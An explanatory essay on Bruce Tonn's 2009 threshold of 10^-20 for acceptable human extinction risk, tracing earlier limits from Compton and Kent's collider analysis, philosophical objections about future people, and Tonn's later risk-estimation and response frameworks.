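# Bruce Tonn's Threshold for Acceptable Human Extinction Risk

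## How acceptable catastrophe risk was calculated before 2009

In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, the futurist Bruce Tonn (2009) derived acceptable levels of extinction risk from three obligations to future generations. The resulting figures are all at or below $10^{-20}$, or one chance in a hundred billion billion. A few people had already tried to set limits on world-ending risks, and their methods give some idea of how anyone could reach a figure so small.

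An acceptable risk is the highest probability of a harm permitted by a stated standard, such as a regulator's rule or a moral principle. When the harm is human extinction, that probability serves as an extinction threshold. Anyone who accepts the standard must judge a higher probability unacceptable.

Analysts often multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill, because probability alone leaves out the size of the toll. The result is the expected number of deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people counts as one expected death, although the actual toll will be either zero or a million.

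A probability also needs a time horizon, the period to which it applies. If a catastrophe has the same probability $p$ in every year, the chance that it happens at some point in $T$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^T$$

because $(1-p)^T$ is the chance of getting through all $T$ years unharmed. When $pT$ is small the result is very close to $pT$, so a risk of $10^{-6}$ a year comes to about one in a thousand over 1,000 years. The shortcut breaks down for larger risks. At one in a thousand a year, $pT$ over 1,000 years is 1, which would mean certain disaster, while the full formula gives about 63 percent.

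It also matters whether a number is an estimate or a risk bound. An estimate is somebody's best judgement of an event's probability, while a risk bound is an upper limit that may be far above the true probability. For example, if a machine has run 1,000 times without an accident, the accident rate is probably no higher than a few in a thousand, and it may well be zero.

### Compton's three in a million

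The oldest reported limit on the risk of a world-ending accident seems to come from a secondhand account of the Manhattan Project. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the question seriously enough to travel to Michigan and discuss it with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory.

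Seventeen years later, in the Sunday newspaper supplement *The American Weekly*, the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. By Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if calculations had put the chance of vaporizing the earth above "approximately three in one million", but the result was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at that limit equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

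It is hard to see what calculation could have produced that probability of a bomb igniting the atmosphere. In a 1946 Los Alamos report, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin computed a "safety factor", the rate at which the heated air loses energy divided by the rate at which fusion produces it (Wiescher and Langanke 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). The fire dies out as long as this ratio stays above one, but the ratio is not a probability. The report concluded that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experimental foundations made further work "highly desirable" (quoted in Baum 2014, *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*). Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first bomb test in July 1945. Physicists at Oak Ridge did so in the 1950s and found fusion even less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

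Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, rejected the figure whenever it came up. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in the 1970s. The physicist Adrian Kent asked him about it through an intermediary in 2000. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), Bethe replied that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

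It is less clear whether Compton ever said it. Kent infers that he did, because he apparently never corrected Buck, and a scientist wrongly accused of gambling with humanity's future would surely have wanted to. But in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the science writer Philip Ball observes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview really took place. Bethe thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He also said, in a 1991 interview transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that Compton had not seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. The figure therefore shows at most what risk one senior scientist may have thought tolerable in a war against Nazi Germany, and is not evidence of how dangerous the bomb was.

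### Kent's limits for collider experiments

Kent's paper was mainly about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York. He first posted the paper in 2000, as the collider was starting up, and revised it in 2003. He complained that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead.

The catastrophe physicists had studied most closely involved strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that contain strange quarks alongside the up and down quarks of ordinary matter. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had converted the entire Earth into strange matter. There are strong theoretical reasons to think this cannot happen. Two groups of physicists also looked for astronomical evidence. Cosmic rays have been causing collisions similar to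 those in particle colliders for billions of years, so if dangerous strangelets were easy to make, the Moon would be gone and astronomers would see stars explode more often than they do.

Arnon Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of supernovae to conclude that the chance of RHIC quickly destroying the Earth was below $2\times10^{-8}$ over its planned ten years. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the same bound as $2\times10^{-9}$ a year. Wit Busza and colleagues used the survival of the Moon to obtain bounds between $2\times10^{-11}$ and $10^{-5}$, depending on how pessimistic their assumptions were.

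Both groups at first misinterpreted their own risk bounds. Dar's group wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At the group's bound of $2\times10^{-9}$ a year, $pT$ over that period is 1, which allows a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth. Busza's group said a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but dropped the phrase after Kent objected.

All of these figures are upper bounds, and the true risk may be exactly zero, as current theory implies. Kent's rule is to ask whether the experiment should proceed if the probability of catastrophe were equal to the bound. If it should not, the bound alone is not sufficient reassurance, and the case for safety also needs other support.

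He then applied the rule to Dar's bound, with a world population of 6 billion:

$$2\times10^{-8}\times 6\times10^{9}=120 \text{ expected deaths}$$

The expected number of deaths falls below one only if the probability of catastrophe is under about $1.6\times10^{-10}$. The most favourable of Busza's bounds meets this condition, at roughly an eighth of a death, while the least favourable allows 60,000 deaths.

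Alvaro de Rujula, one of Dar's co-authors and the leader of CERN's safety panel, called this multiplication "absurd". A risk of $2\times10^{-8}$ does look negligible to a single person, since it is comparable to the chance that a shark will kill a given American this year. Kent defends the calculation with two premises from standard risk analysis. The first is that rational people are normally risk-averse, so a gamble is at least as bad as a certain loss of the same average size. The second is that the loss of $N$ lives is at least $N$ times as bad as the loss of one. Together, these premises imply that a $2\times10^{-8}$ chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent thinks it clear that no government would have authorized RHIC on those terms, and guesses that most people would put the acceptable number of certain deaths at about ten or fewer. The second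 premise is easier to dispute, because someone could avoid the conclusion by holding that each further death adds less to a disaster than the one before, though few officials would defend that view in public.

This shows that Dar's bound is too weak, but not what bound would be strong enough. To find one, Kent turned to the 1992 advice of Britain's National Radiological Protection Board on burying solid radioactive waste. The Board required the risk of serious harm to health to stay below $10^{-5}$ a year and called for continued efforts to reduce it until it fell below $10^{-6}$. It set a separate limit of $10^{-6}$ a year for unlikely natural events that could cause serious harm. These limits apply to the people whose habits or location expose them most, typically a few to a few hundred people. Kent interprets the policy as forbidding a risk above $10^{-6}$ a year of killing about five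 people.

That allowance amounts to $5\times10^{-6}$ expected deaths a year. If the event would kill 6 billion people instead of five, the same allowance permits a probability of

$$\frac{5\times10^{-6}}{6\times10^{9}}\approx 8\times10^{-16}\text{ per year}$$

or $10^{-15}$ in round numbers. Kent wants the bound to be well below even this, since risk aversion makes one enormous loss worse than many small ones. Dar's bound is about two million times too high.

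Kent's arithmetic is more secure than his step from radiation policy to extinction. The policy limits the risk to the most exposed individual, whereas his conversion limits expected deaths. A $10^{-6}$ yearly chance of human extinction exposes each person to a risk of $10^{-6}$, which the individual limit would allow. Kent's figure is nine orders of magnitude lower entirely because he counts the victims. His result also depends on which of the Board's figures he starts from. Jones and Mobbs, in *Radiological Protection Objectives for the Land-based Disposal of Solid Radioactive Wastes*, which replaced the 1992 advice, set a limit of $10^{-5}$ a year for a highly exposed individual. The same conversion would give about $10^{-14}$.

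So far the calculation counts only people alive today. Kent sees no good reason to prefer an unknown contemporary to an unknown successor, and the Board took a similar line, granting people at any future date at least the protection that people have now. It took the distant future quite literally: The Independent reported that its method of assessing risk assumed subsistence farmers living on top of the country's waste repository in west Cumbria. Kent's own estimate of how many future people are at stake is avowedly crude. He supposes a population of $10^{10}$, lives of 100 years and another billion years on Earth:

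$$10^{10}\times\frac{10^{9}}{10^{2}}=10^{17}\text{ lives}$$

This is about ten million times the present population, so the limit falls by the same factor, from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-22}$ a year.

The limit falls tenfold each time the assumed future grows tenfold. Kent leaves out the settlement of other planets, which would lower the limit further. He also assumes that humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting as long as the Earth does; if that chance were only one in a thousand, the limit would rise to about $10^{-19}$. He admits that it is unclear who is harmed when future people never come to exist. As a simpler test, he suggests asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving the planet habitable. Anyone who thinks it would not be far worse has no reason to set the limit below $10^{-15}$.

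### Objections to such strict limits

One objection is that these limits count the harm a risk could do but ignore the benefits of taking it. Kent partly agrees. The chance that RHIC would lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives may be small, but it need not be small compared with $10^{-15}$, and it should be considered along with the chance of an unforeseen discovery that does great harm. He does not think the objection affects the argument from 120 deaths, because people who would refuse to let RHIC kill 120 people for certain have already taken its benefits into account. Benefits also cannot make a risk negligible. They can only make it worth taking, which RHIC's defenders had not argued.

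Others told Kent that life is about more than survival, and that people happily accept danger for pleasure. He calls this arguable, but he knows of no other value that enough people agree on for it to replace lives as the basis of public policy.

Physicists at Brookhaven and CERN had also discussed a more practical standard, under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risks humanity already faces. Using the risk from asteroids gives a limit of about $10^{-9}$ a year, a million times looser than Kent's $10^{-15}$. Kent knew thoughtful people who found this standard reasonable, but he argued that although everyone now alive will almost certainly die within 120 years anyway, an industry could not justify killing 10,000 unwilling people a year by pointing out that nature kills far more.

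The strongest objection is that the standard is utopian, and that taking it seriously would halt much ordinary human activity as well as collider physics. Kent replies that nobody had tried it. He argues that regulators already work with limits of $10^{-6}$, and that more theoretical work, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have tightened the RHIC bounds a great deal. He accepts that some interesting experiments might have to wait or never happen. He would reconsider a consistent policy if it proved unworkable, but wants to see specific examples first.

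Ord and colleagues later identified a difficulty that more physics may not remove. A safety report gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Call the reported probability $r$, the chance that the argument is flawed $f$, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed $d$. The full probability is then

$$(1-f)\,r+f\,d$$

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Dar's analysis takes around 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the analysis has a 0.3 percent chance of containing a mistake. The general cosmic-ray argument, on which RHIC's safety report relied,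 had a gap that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed only after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival so far is not enough to show that such collisions are safe, because nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction.

The history of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) gives further grounds for doubt. Johnson (2017) recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams of theorists showed that, on certain assumptions, the LHC could. In 2007 a magnet exploded in a test because of a simple imbalance of forces that four engineering reviews had missed. Outside scrutiny is hard to arrange, since about half of the world's particle physicists do research at CERN and many of the rest know them. All five members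 of the group that assessed the collider's safety came from CERN's theory division.

A limit like Kent's is therefore much harder to verify than to meet, though this doesn't mean that the collider was dangerous. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 contained a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below $10^{-11}$ before anyone could claim to have met the $10^{-15}$ standard, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could support such a number. Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments for the same conclusion, so that one can hold if another fails. This helps, but showing that a risk is below $10^{-22}$ would take a very large number of them.

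Kent wanted governments and scientists to agree on acceptable limits well before any risky experiment, with help from experts who had no stake in the experiment. He did not expect them to settle on one figure, because he thought democratic debate was too varied. It seemed unlikely, for example, that they would agree that global catastrophe risks are negligible if and only if they are lower than $10^{-20}$. Because of this variety, he hoped others would publish carefully argued positions of their own.

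## Tonn's three obligations and the figure of 10^-20

Tonn proposed his threshold in the September 2009 issue of *Futures* (volume 41, number 7). Three issues later, *Are we doomed?* (Tonn and MacGregor, 2009) introduced the journal's special issue on human extinction. Kent was a physicist worried about a particular machine, whereas Tonn came to the subject through environmental policy and wanted to know what people now alive owe to the very distant future.

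In *Distant futures and the environment* (2002), Tonn had assumed that humans have an obligation to ensure that Earth's life survives even after the planet becomes uninhabitable. This takes intelligence, and at present only humans might have enough. He thought evolution was unlikely to produce another species capable of this if humans died out. He also assumed that a catastrophic die-off of other species would drive humans extinct, and concluded that preventing one was imperative.

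Much of this argument depends on how likely a replacement for humans is. Tonn returned to the point in *Futures sustainability* (2007) with a thought experiment. Let $p_1$ be the probability that humans avoid extinction and "transcend oblivion", $p_2$ the probability that intelligent life would evolve again if humans died out, and $p_3$ the probability that the new species would then manage what humans had not. Human extinction would be better for life from Earth only if

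$$p_2\,p_3>p_1$$

Tonn concluded that humans are "earth-life's best bet". The inequality is hard to satisfy because the product of two probabilities is never larger than either of them. If the successors would be no better at surviving than humans are, $p_3$ is at most $p_1$, and the inequality fails however likely they are to evolve. The comparison also slightly favors the successors, since they might still get their chance if humans went extinct millions of years from now.

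A possible successor also makes little difference to an extinction threshold. Suppose humans have a 50% chance of carrying life off the planet, and successors would have a 10% chance. Human extinction would then reduce life's chance of leaving the planet by 40 percentage points instead of 50. This loosens the limit by a quarter, a tiny change compared with the twenty powers of ten in Tonn's result.

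### What each criterion asks for

In the abstract of the 2009 paper, Tonn calls the three obligations the Fairness Criterion, the Unfinished Business Criterion and the Maintaining Options Criterion. The abstract doesn't define them, specify a time horizon or population, or give any of the steps from the obligations to the figure. Tonn's other work and other people's accounts give a fair idea of what each obligation requires, but they are less helpful on how Tonn turns it into a number.

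Fairness is the easiest of the three obligations to connect with a probability. In *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction* (2025), Bruce Tonn and the physician Christopher Tonn compare futurists with doctors, who promise to do no harm to any patient. They call extinction the "ultimate harm" that current generations may be imposing on future ones. Tonn's article *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction* refers to an existing framework that covers both extinction and premature, involuntary deaths from environmental risks. A natural reading is that people alive now are obliged not to impose risks on later generations that they would refuse to bear themselves.

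That principle could lead to very different limits. If it only caps the risk to each individual, as the radiation rules do, it allows a yearly extinction risk as high as $10^{-6}$. A limit near $10^{-20}$ requires adding up the expected harm to everyone. Even then, a $10^{-20}$ chance of killing the nearly 7 billion people alive in 2009 comes to less than one ten-billionth of an expected death. No regulator sets a limit that low, so the figure must rest mostly on future lives or something else of enormous value.

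The Unfinished Business Criterion belongs to an older line of thought. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, lists Tonn's paper among several works suggesting that extinction would be regrettable because humanity still has important work to do. His main source for the idea is the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who wrote in 1978 that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because the story had been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours were incomplete. Bennett did not think that the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them, and he eventually treated his wish for humanity to continue as a personal preference.

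Tonn counts unfinished business as an obligation to future generations, so he evidently meant more than a preference. The work he had in mind may include the project from his 2002 paper, carrying life beyond a dying Earth, though the abstract doesn't specify any. Other philosophers think the obligation is to past people, whose sacrifices would otherwise be wasted. Knutzen is sceptical of this, and thinks the work can be worth finishing even if humanity owes it to nobody. The obligation could limit the acceptable risk of extinction by requiring a minimum chance that the work gets done. If a project needs another million years, a 99 percent chance of avoiding extinction for that long requires a yearly risk below about $10^{-8}$.

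The Maintaining Options Criterion protects the freedom of later generations to "explore their own paths through time and space", as Tonn and Tonn put it. Extinction is the extreme violation because it removes every option, but a generation could also fail in this duty by leaving its descendants safe and comfortable with only one way to live. Tonn and Tonn list this duty separately from the duty to prevent extinction, alongside duties to leave sustainable societies and to protect the essential nature of being human. The list has grown over the years, and Tonn's 2021 book has a chapter on twelve "perpetual obligations".

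However, it is hard to see how anyone would count paths. Counting the people who would have chosen among them gives much the same answer as the fairness criterion. One could instead treat the whole range of options as a single thing that extinction would destroy, but someone would then have to decide what it is worth.

### From a duty to a number

Any such derivation needs three inputs: what is at stake, how much loss is tolerable, and the time horizon. If extinction would cost $N$ lives, and the tolerable expected loss over $T$ years is $L$ lives, the acceptable risk over the whole period is

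$$P=\frac{L}{N}$$

For probabilities this small, dividing $P$ by $T$ gives the acceptable risk per year.

The following illustration is not Tonn's own. Suppose extinction would cost $10^{17}$ lives, Kent's figure for another billion years on Earth, and that an expected loss of one life every 1,000 years is tolerable. The acceptable risk is then $10^{-17}$ per 1,000 years, or $10^{-20}$ a year. If the future holds a thousand times as many people, perhaps because humans settle other planets, then $10^{20}$ lives are at stake. With the same tolerance, the acceptable risk falls to $10^{-20}$ per 1,000 years, or $10^{-23}$ a year.

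The figure $10^{-20}$ appears in both versions of the future, as a yearly limit in one and a limit for a millennium in the other, so the exponent alone doesn't show which assumptions produced it. The tolerance matters as much as the population, so accepting an expected loss of 1,000 lives instead of one exactly cancels the effect of the larger future.

Without a time horizon, we also can't tell whether Tonn is stricter than Kent. If $10^{-20}$ is a yearly probability, it is 100 times looser than the $10^{-22}$ that Kent reached by counting future lives, though still 100,000 times stricter than his $10^{-15}$ for people alive today. If it covers 1,000 years, it comes to $10^{-23}$ a year, which is ten times stricter than Kent's lower figure. It may cover a millennium, because *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction* suggests a 1,000-year planning horizon. *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*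 (Tonn and Stiefel, 2014) uses the same period and restates the obligations as "no regrets, fairness, maintain options". But this doesn't establish what period the 2009 figure covers. And since Tonn's results are all "at or below" $10^{-20}$, some of them may be much stricter.

The tolerable loss is the input people are least likely to agree on. A very cautious person might set it close to zero on behalf of future generations, who would have to live with the consequences. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, non-identity, and extinction*, doubt that anyone needs to take other people's attitudes to risk into account. They add that the case for doing so is even weaker for future people because of a version of the non-identity problem, which arises because present choices help determine who will ever exist. If they are right, the present generation has to defend an extremely low tolerance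 as its own view, not its descendants'.

### Fairness to people who may never exist

Calculations like these depend mostly on future lives, which some philosophers would leave out. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and inflict psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two are admissible under contractualism. In T. M. Scanlon's form of this moral theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals' own reasons can justify rejecting a principle, so it is not enough that the world as a whole would be worse.

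If people follow a principle that permits them not to create a certain person, that person never exists and bears no burden, so nobody has a complaint. Finneron-Burns adds that existence is not an interest in itself, because a person must exist before having any interests. She also worries that if possible people could object to not being created, every action might turn out to be wrong, depending on how much weight their objections had.

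Much of the duty of fairness still holds under this argument. If nuclear waste buried today kills everyone alive in 500 years, the victims will be real people with a real complaint. The argument rules out only the claims of people who would have been born after them. For an extinction today, that returns Kent's limit to $10^{-15}$ a year.

Scanlon's insistence on individual reasons may loosen the limit much further, because it also seems to rule out adding together the small complaints of many living people. Each person's complaint about a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an extinction would then be roughly as strong as a complaint about any other one-in-a-million risk of death. The Maintaining Options Criterion has a similar problem, because extinction would leave no future people whose options could be reduced.

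Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that Finneron-Burns considers only people's interest in avoiding burdens, when they also have an interest in receiving benefits. Drawing on Derek Parfit's last paper, they argue that a happy life can be good for the person who lives it without being better for that person than never existing. On this view, anyone who prevents such a life withholds a benefit, even though nobody ends up worse off. They also suspect Finneron-Burns would agree that it is wrong to create a person whose life would be worse than nothing. If so, she can't dismiss a benefit or burden merely because it comes from being brought into existence.

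This last comparison is not decisive, because the miserable person exists and can complain, while the happy person who was never created cannot. Beard and Kaczmarek admit that their arguments would not force a determined contractualist to change position. They claim only that contractualism allows people to count possible people, without requiring it.

They also suggest that a claim to be brought into existence may carry less weight than the claims of people who exist anyway. This would deal with the worry about everyday actions, but it makes little difference to a threshold. If each possible life counts for a thousandth of an actual one, Kent's limit rises only from $10^{-22}$ to about $10^{-19}$. The discount has to reach roughly ten million to one before possible people stop dominating the sum. Whether possible people count at all therefore matters much more to the disagreement than how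 much they count.

Current policy gives some support to leaving future people out. When officials value a safer road, they count the people it will save but routinely ignore those people's descendants, whose total well-being will probably be much greater. The philosopher John Broome gave this example, and Johann Frick uses it to defend the view that adding a person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. Beard and Kaczmarek think a better explanation is that officials know too little about the descendants' lives to value them. They point out that people do consider future lives when a measure is meant to improve them, as with genetic screening for disabilities.

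But screening is mainly about how well future people will live, whereas an extinction threshold depends on the value of there being future people at all. The radiation rules Kent started from have the same limitation, because they protect whoever is alive when the waste leaks but don't cover people whom an accident would prevent from being born. A fairness standard modelled on existing regulation would therefore have trouble justifying a threshold as low as $10^{-20}$.

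### Whether unfinished business can yield a number

Knutzen's account of unfinished business avoids this dispute because it doesn't require unborn people to have any claims. He separates the value of keeping something going, which he calls perpetuation-value, from the value of getting closer to a worthwhile goal, which he calls progress-value. Art probably has no overall goal, so it makes sense to want it to continue but not to want it completed. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, and extinction would be bad partly because it would cut that effort short.

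Knutzen thinks progress of this kind matters even when it doesn't improve anyone's welfare. For example, he believes it would be meaningful for future scientists to find a unified theory of physical forces or learn how common intelligent life is in the universe. He considers the objection that this is like arranging people with lights into a beautiful pattern visible only from space, where nobody will ever see it. He answers that science pursues something of real value and gives meaning to the lives of those who take part, but he concedes that this won't persuade someone who already believes that only welfare matters.

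Tonn's long-term project only partly fits this account. Humans could reach the goal of getting life off the Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable, but the work of keeping that life alive afterwards would never be finished.

Extinction may also be the wrong event to set a limit on. In a later paper, *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. Humans would survive, but their science would stop, so a standard based on unfinished business should cover the virus too. She also observes that if "humanity" means certain abilities and achievements, it could continue without any humans. One of Tonn's successor species might then finish the work.

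The greater difficulty is deriving a probability from Knutzen's reason. Kent's limit falls as the assumed future grows, but progress-value is bounded, because more people or more time cannot make a completed project more complete. Knutzen accepts that the reason would disappear if humanity ever finished all its important work. Someone could decide that completing science is worth $10^{17}$ lives and obtain $10^{-22}$ a year by Kent's method, but the answer would depend entirely on that decision. Knutzen deliberately does not say how much weight his reason has, and he allows that welfare considerations might almost always outweigh it.

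Setting a minimum chance of success does produce a limit on extinction risk without assigning a value to the project. But for a project that needs another million years, a limit of $10^{-20}$ a year requires that the chance of extinction interrupting it be no more than one in a hundred trillion. Knutzen mentions that science could also fall short because nature may not be fully comprehensible, or because human minds may be too limited to understand it. If there is a 1 percent chance of that, reducing the risk of extinction over the million years from one in a million to one in a hundred trillion would raise the overall chance of success by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

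## From a threshold to action: Tonn's later work

In the same year, Tonn extended his obligations to other species in *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, published in the *Journal of Cosmology*. He derived similar, very strict standards for the loss of species on a massive scale. He argues that humanity meets the standards for human extinction and for the extinction of all life on Earth "by chance, not by design", and is nowhere close to meeting the others.

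That is a surprising claim to make about a limit near $10^{-20}$. In the same abstract, Tonn says that researchers still have much to do before they can estimate the probability of massive losses of life over 1,000 years. It is hard to see how anyone could know that a risk meets such a limit without being able to estimate it. His later work also seems to contradict the claim. By 2014, Tonn and Stiefel were writing that many people agree the risk of human extinction is "high and intolerable". Perhaps he meant only that nothing was wiping out humans in 2009 the way people were wiping out other species, which would be true but would be little help in estimating the probability of extinction.

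### Methods for estimating the risk

The missing estimates were the subject of Tonn's next work on the problem. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, observed that researchers and commissions had called the risk of extinction high without using any rigorous method suited to it. They compared seven candidates, four of them traditional:

- simple elicitation, which means asking experts for a number
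- "whole evidence" Bayesian assessment, in which assessors update a starting probability on the evidence taken as a whole
- evidential reasoning with imprecise probabilities, which gives a range
- Bayesian networks, which break an event into linked causes and calculate their combined effect

The other three were new. One builds a model of influences from environmental scans, which is what futurists call systematic searches for emerging trends. Another gives experts extinction scenarios as anchors before asking for their estimates. The last uses heavy computation to model many possible worlds.

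Tonn and Stiefel judged the methods on the effort they take, their transparency, their accuracy in other fields, and whether academics and policymakers would believe the results. They also considered whether each method could model extinction itself and use scientific estimates of the events leading up to it. They recommended combining the methods.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, endorse most of Tonn and Stiefel's recommendations. After reviewing 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard, they also found no single best method, though they wanted researchers to consult experts in structured ways more often. The estimates they reviewed vary enormously. One researcher compared his own estimate for severe solar storms with somebody else's and concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly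 unlikely and surprisingly likely". Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic, and got answers more than seven orders of magnitude apart.

Combining methods is sensible, but it makes a threshold of $10^{-20}$ even harder to meet, because the highest estimates almost entirely determine a weighted average. If six methods give a risk of zero and a seventh, with only 1 percent of the weight, gives one in a million, the average is $10^{-8}$.

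### Upper and lower probabilities

An average also hides how little anyone knows. The alternative is to give two numbers, a lower probability that counts only the evidence for an event, and an upper probability that counts everything the evidence fails to rule out. Suppose a bag holds 100 balls, of which 10 are red, 60 are blue and 30 are of unknown colour. The lower probability of drawing a red ball is 0.1, and the upper probability is 0.4, because any of the unknown balls might be red. The two are related by

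$$\overline{P}(E)=1-\underline{P}(\text{not }E)$$

where $\overline{P}$ is the upper probability and $\underline{P}$ the lower one. Here the lower probability of not drawing red is 0.6, from the blue balls, which gives 0.4 again. The gap of 0.3 measures ignorance.

In their 2014 paper, Tonn and Stiefel set out several patterns that such pairs of probabilities could follow over 1,000 years. They then assessed what society should do about each pattern from three perspectives, which they call no regrets, fairness and maintain options. The possible responses run from Level I, doing nothing, to Level VI, an extreme war footing. Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, later matched these responses with probabilities of extinction over the next 100 years:

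| Level | Response | Probability over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| I | Do nothing | Below $10^{-7}$ |
| II | Minor tax incentives and deployment programs | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| III | Major programs, such as a carbon tax, and major public investment | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ |
| IV | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | $10^{-3}$ to 0.1 |
| V | Rationing, population control and strict regulation | 0.1 to 1 |
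| VI | Extreme war footing, with the economy organized around reducing the risk | Imminent danger |

An example with invented numbers shows how a pattern can lead to a level. Suppose the chance of extinction over 1,000 years has a lower probability of one in 1,000 and an upper probability of 20 percent, and that the risk is the same in every century. If $P$ is the probability over the whole period, the probability in each century is

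$$q=1-(1-P)^{1/10}$$

This gives a lower probability of about $10^{-4}$ and an upper probability of 0.022. On Turchin and Denkenberger's scale, the lower one calls for Level III and the upper one for Level IV, so the evidence alone isn't enough to choose between introducing something like a carbon tax and starting a new Manhattan Project.

The three perspectives might settle the choice of level, depending on how one interprets them. In climate policy, a "no regrets" measure is usually one that would be worth taking even if the threat were small, which here means Level III. But Tonn and Stiefel list "no regrets" in place of the 2009 paper's "unfinished business", so they may instead have meant regret at seeing humanity's work cut short, which favours Level IV. Fairness probably does too, since later generations would suffer most if the upper probability were right. The duty to maintain options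 supports Level IV in this case, but it might count against going beyond it, because rationing and population control remove options.

The recommended response also depends on when the risk falls. If the whole 20 percent falls in the first century, the upper probability calls for Level V, but if it all falls in the tenth, the scale recommends nothing for now. Waiting could be a mistake. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves point out that the date by which prevention must begin matters more than the date of the catastrophe. For example, extreme global warming might not arrive until the end of a century, but cutting emissions today would still reduce it.

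The threshold has almost no role in this calculation. Tonn and Stiefel wanted to know what society should do once one or more methods put the risk above the acceptable level, which will nearly always happen with a limit of $10^{-20}$. Turchin and Denkenberger's bands contradict that limit, because they recommend doing nothing about a risk of $10^{-8}$ per century, which is ten billion times too high if $10^{-20}$ is a yearly limit.

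### What became of the number

The obligations are easier to trace through Tonn's later work than the $10^{-20}$ figure is. *Philosophical, institutional, and decision making frameworks for meeting obligations to future generations* (Tonn, 2018) cites the threshold paper, along with the collider studies by Dar's and Busza's groups and several works on upper and lower probabilities. The citation shows that Tonn still thought the paper relevant, but not that he still defended the figure.

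The book with the twelve obligations, *Anticipation, Sustainability, Futures and Human Extinction* (Tonn, 2021), also has chapters on policy tools and on institutions meant to last indefinitely. In it, Tonn argues that in times of great peril, policy for the distant future must take precedence over day-to-day policy, a position that resembles the higher levels of the 2014 framework. No numerical limit appears in the chapter titles or the publisher's description.

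In 2025, Tonn and Tonn kept the duties to prevent extinction and maintain options, but they gave no acceptable probability of extinction and didn't cite the threshold paper, which had set the limit at $10^{-20}$. Their main concern was that people find the distant future too abstract and worry about making sacrifices for strangers they can't imagine. They suggested that doctors and futurists talk about children, grandchildren and later descendants instead.

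One of their examples also shows how far the discussion had moved from tiny probabilities. The world's fertility rate was about 2.2 children per woman in 2024, and they write that extinction "will surely follow" if it falls below 2.1 and never recovers. Such a permanent decline may be very unlikely, but putting the chance at one in a hundred billion billion would require a great deal of confidence.

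### The asteroid test

Asteroids allow a firmer comparison, because astronomers can calculate their orbits and geologists have a record of past impacts. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth with a probability of about $10^{-8}$ a year. If Tonn's limit is also a yearly one, this is a trillion times too high:

$$\frac{10^{-8}}{10^{-20}}=10^{12}$$

If the limit covers 1,000 years, the matching probability of an impact is $10^{-5}$, which is $10^{15}$ times too high.

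Kent thinks it very plausible that humans would be among the species lost in such an impact, but he allows another factor of ten for the possibility that they would survive, which lowers the yearly extinction risk to $10^{-9}$. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest treating any global catastrophe as having at least a 1 percent chance of leading to extinction, and cite an estimate that about 100 survivors could be enough to continue the species. Using their 1 percent gives $10^{-10}$ a year, still ten billion times the limit. The risk would meet the limit only if the chance that a 10-kilometre asteroid would kill everyone were below one in a trillion, or one in a quadrillion if the limit covers 1,000 years.

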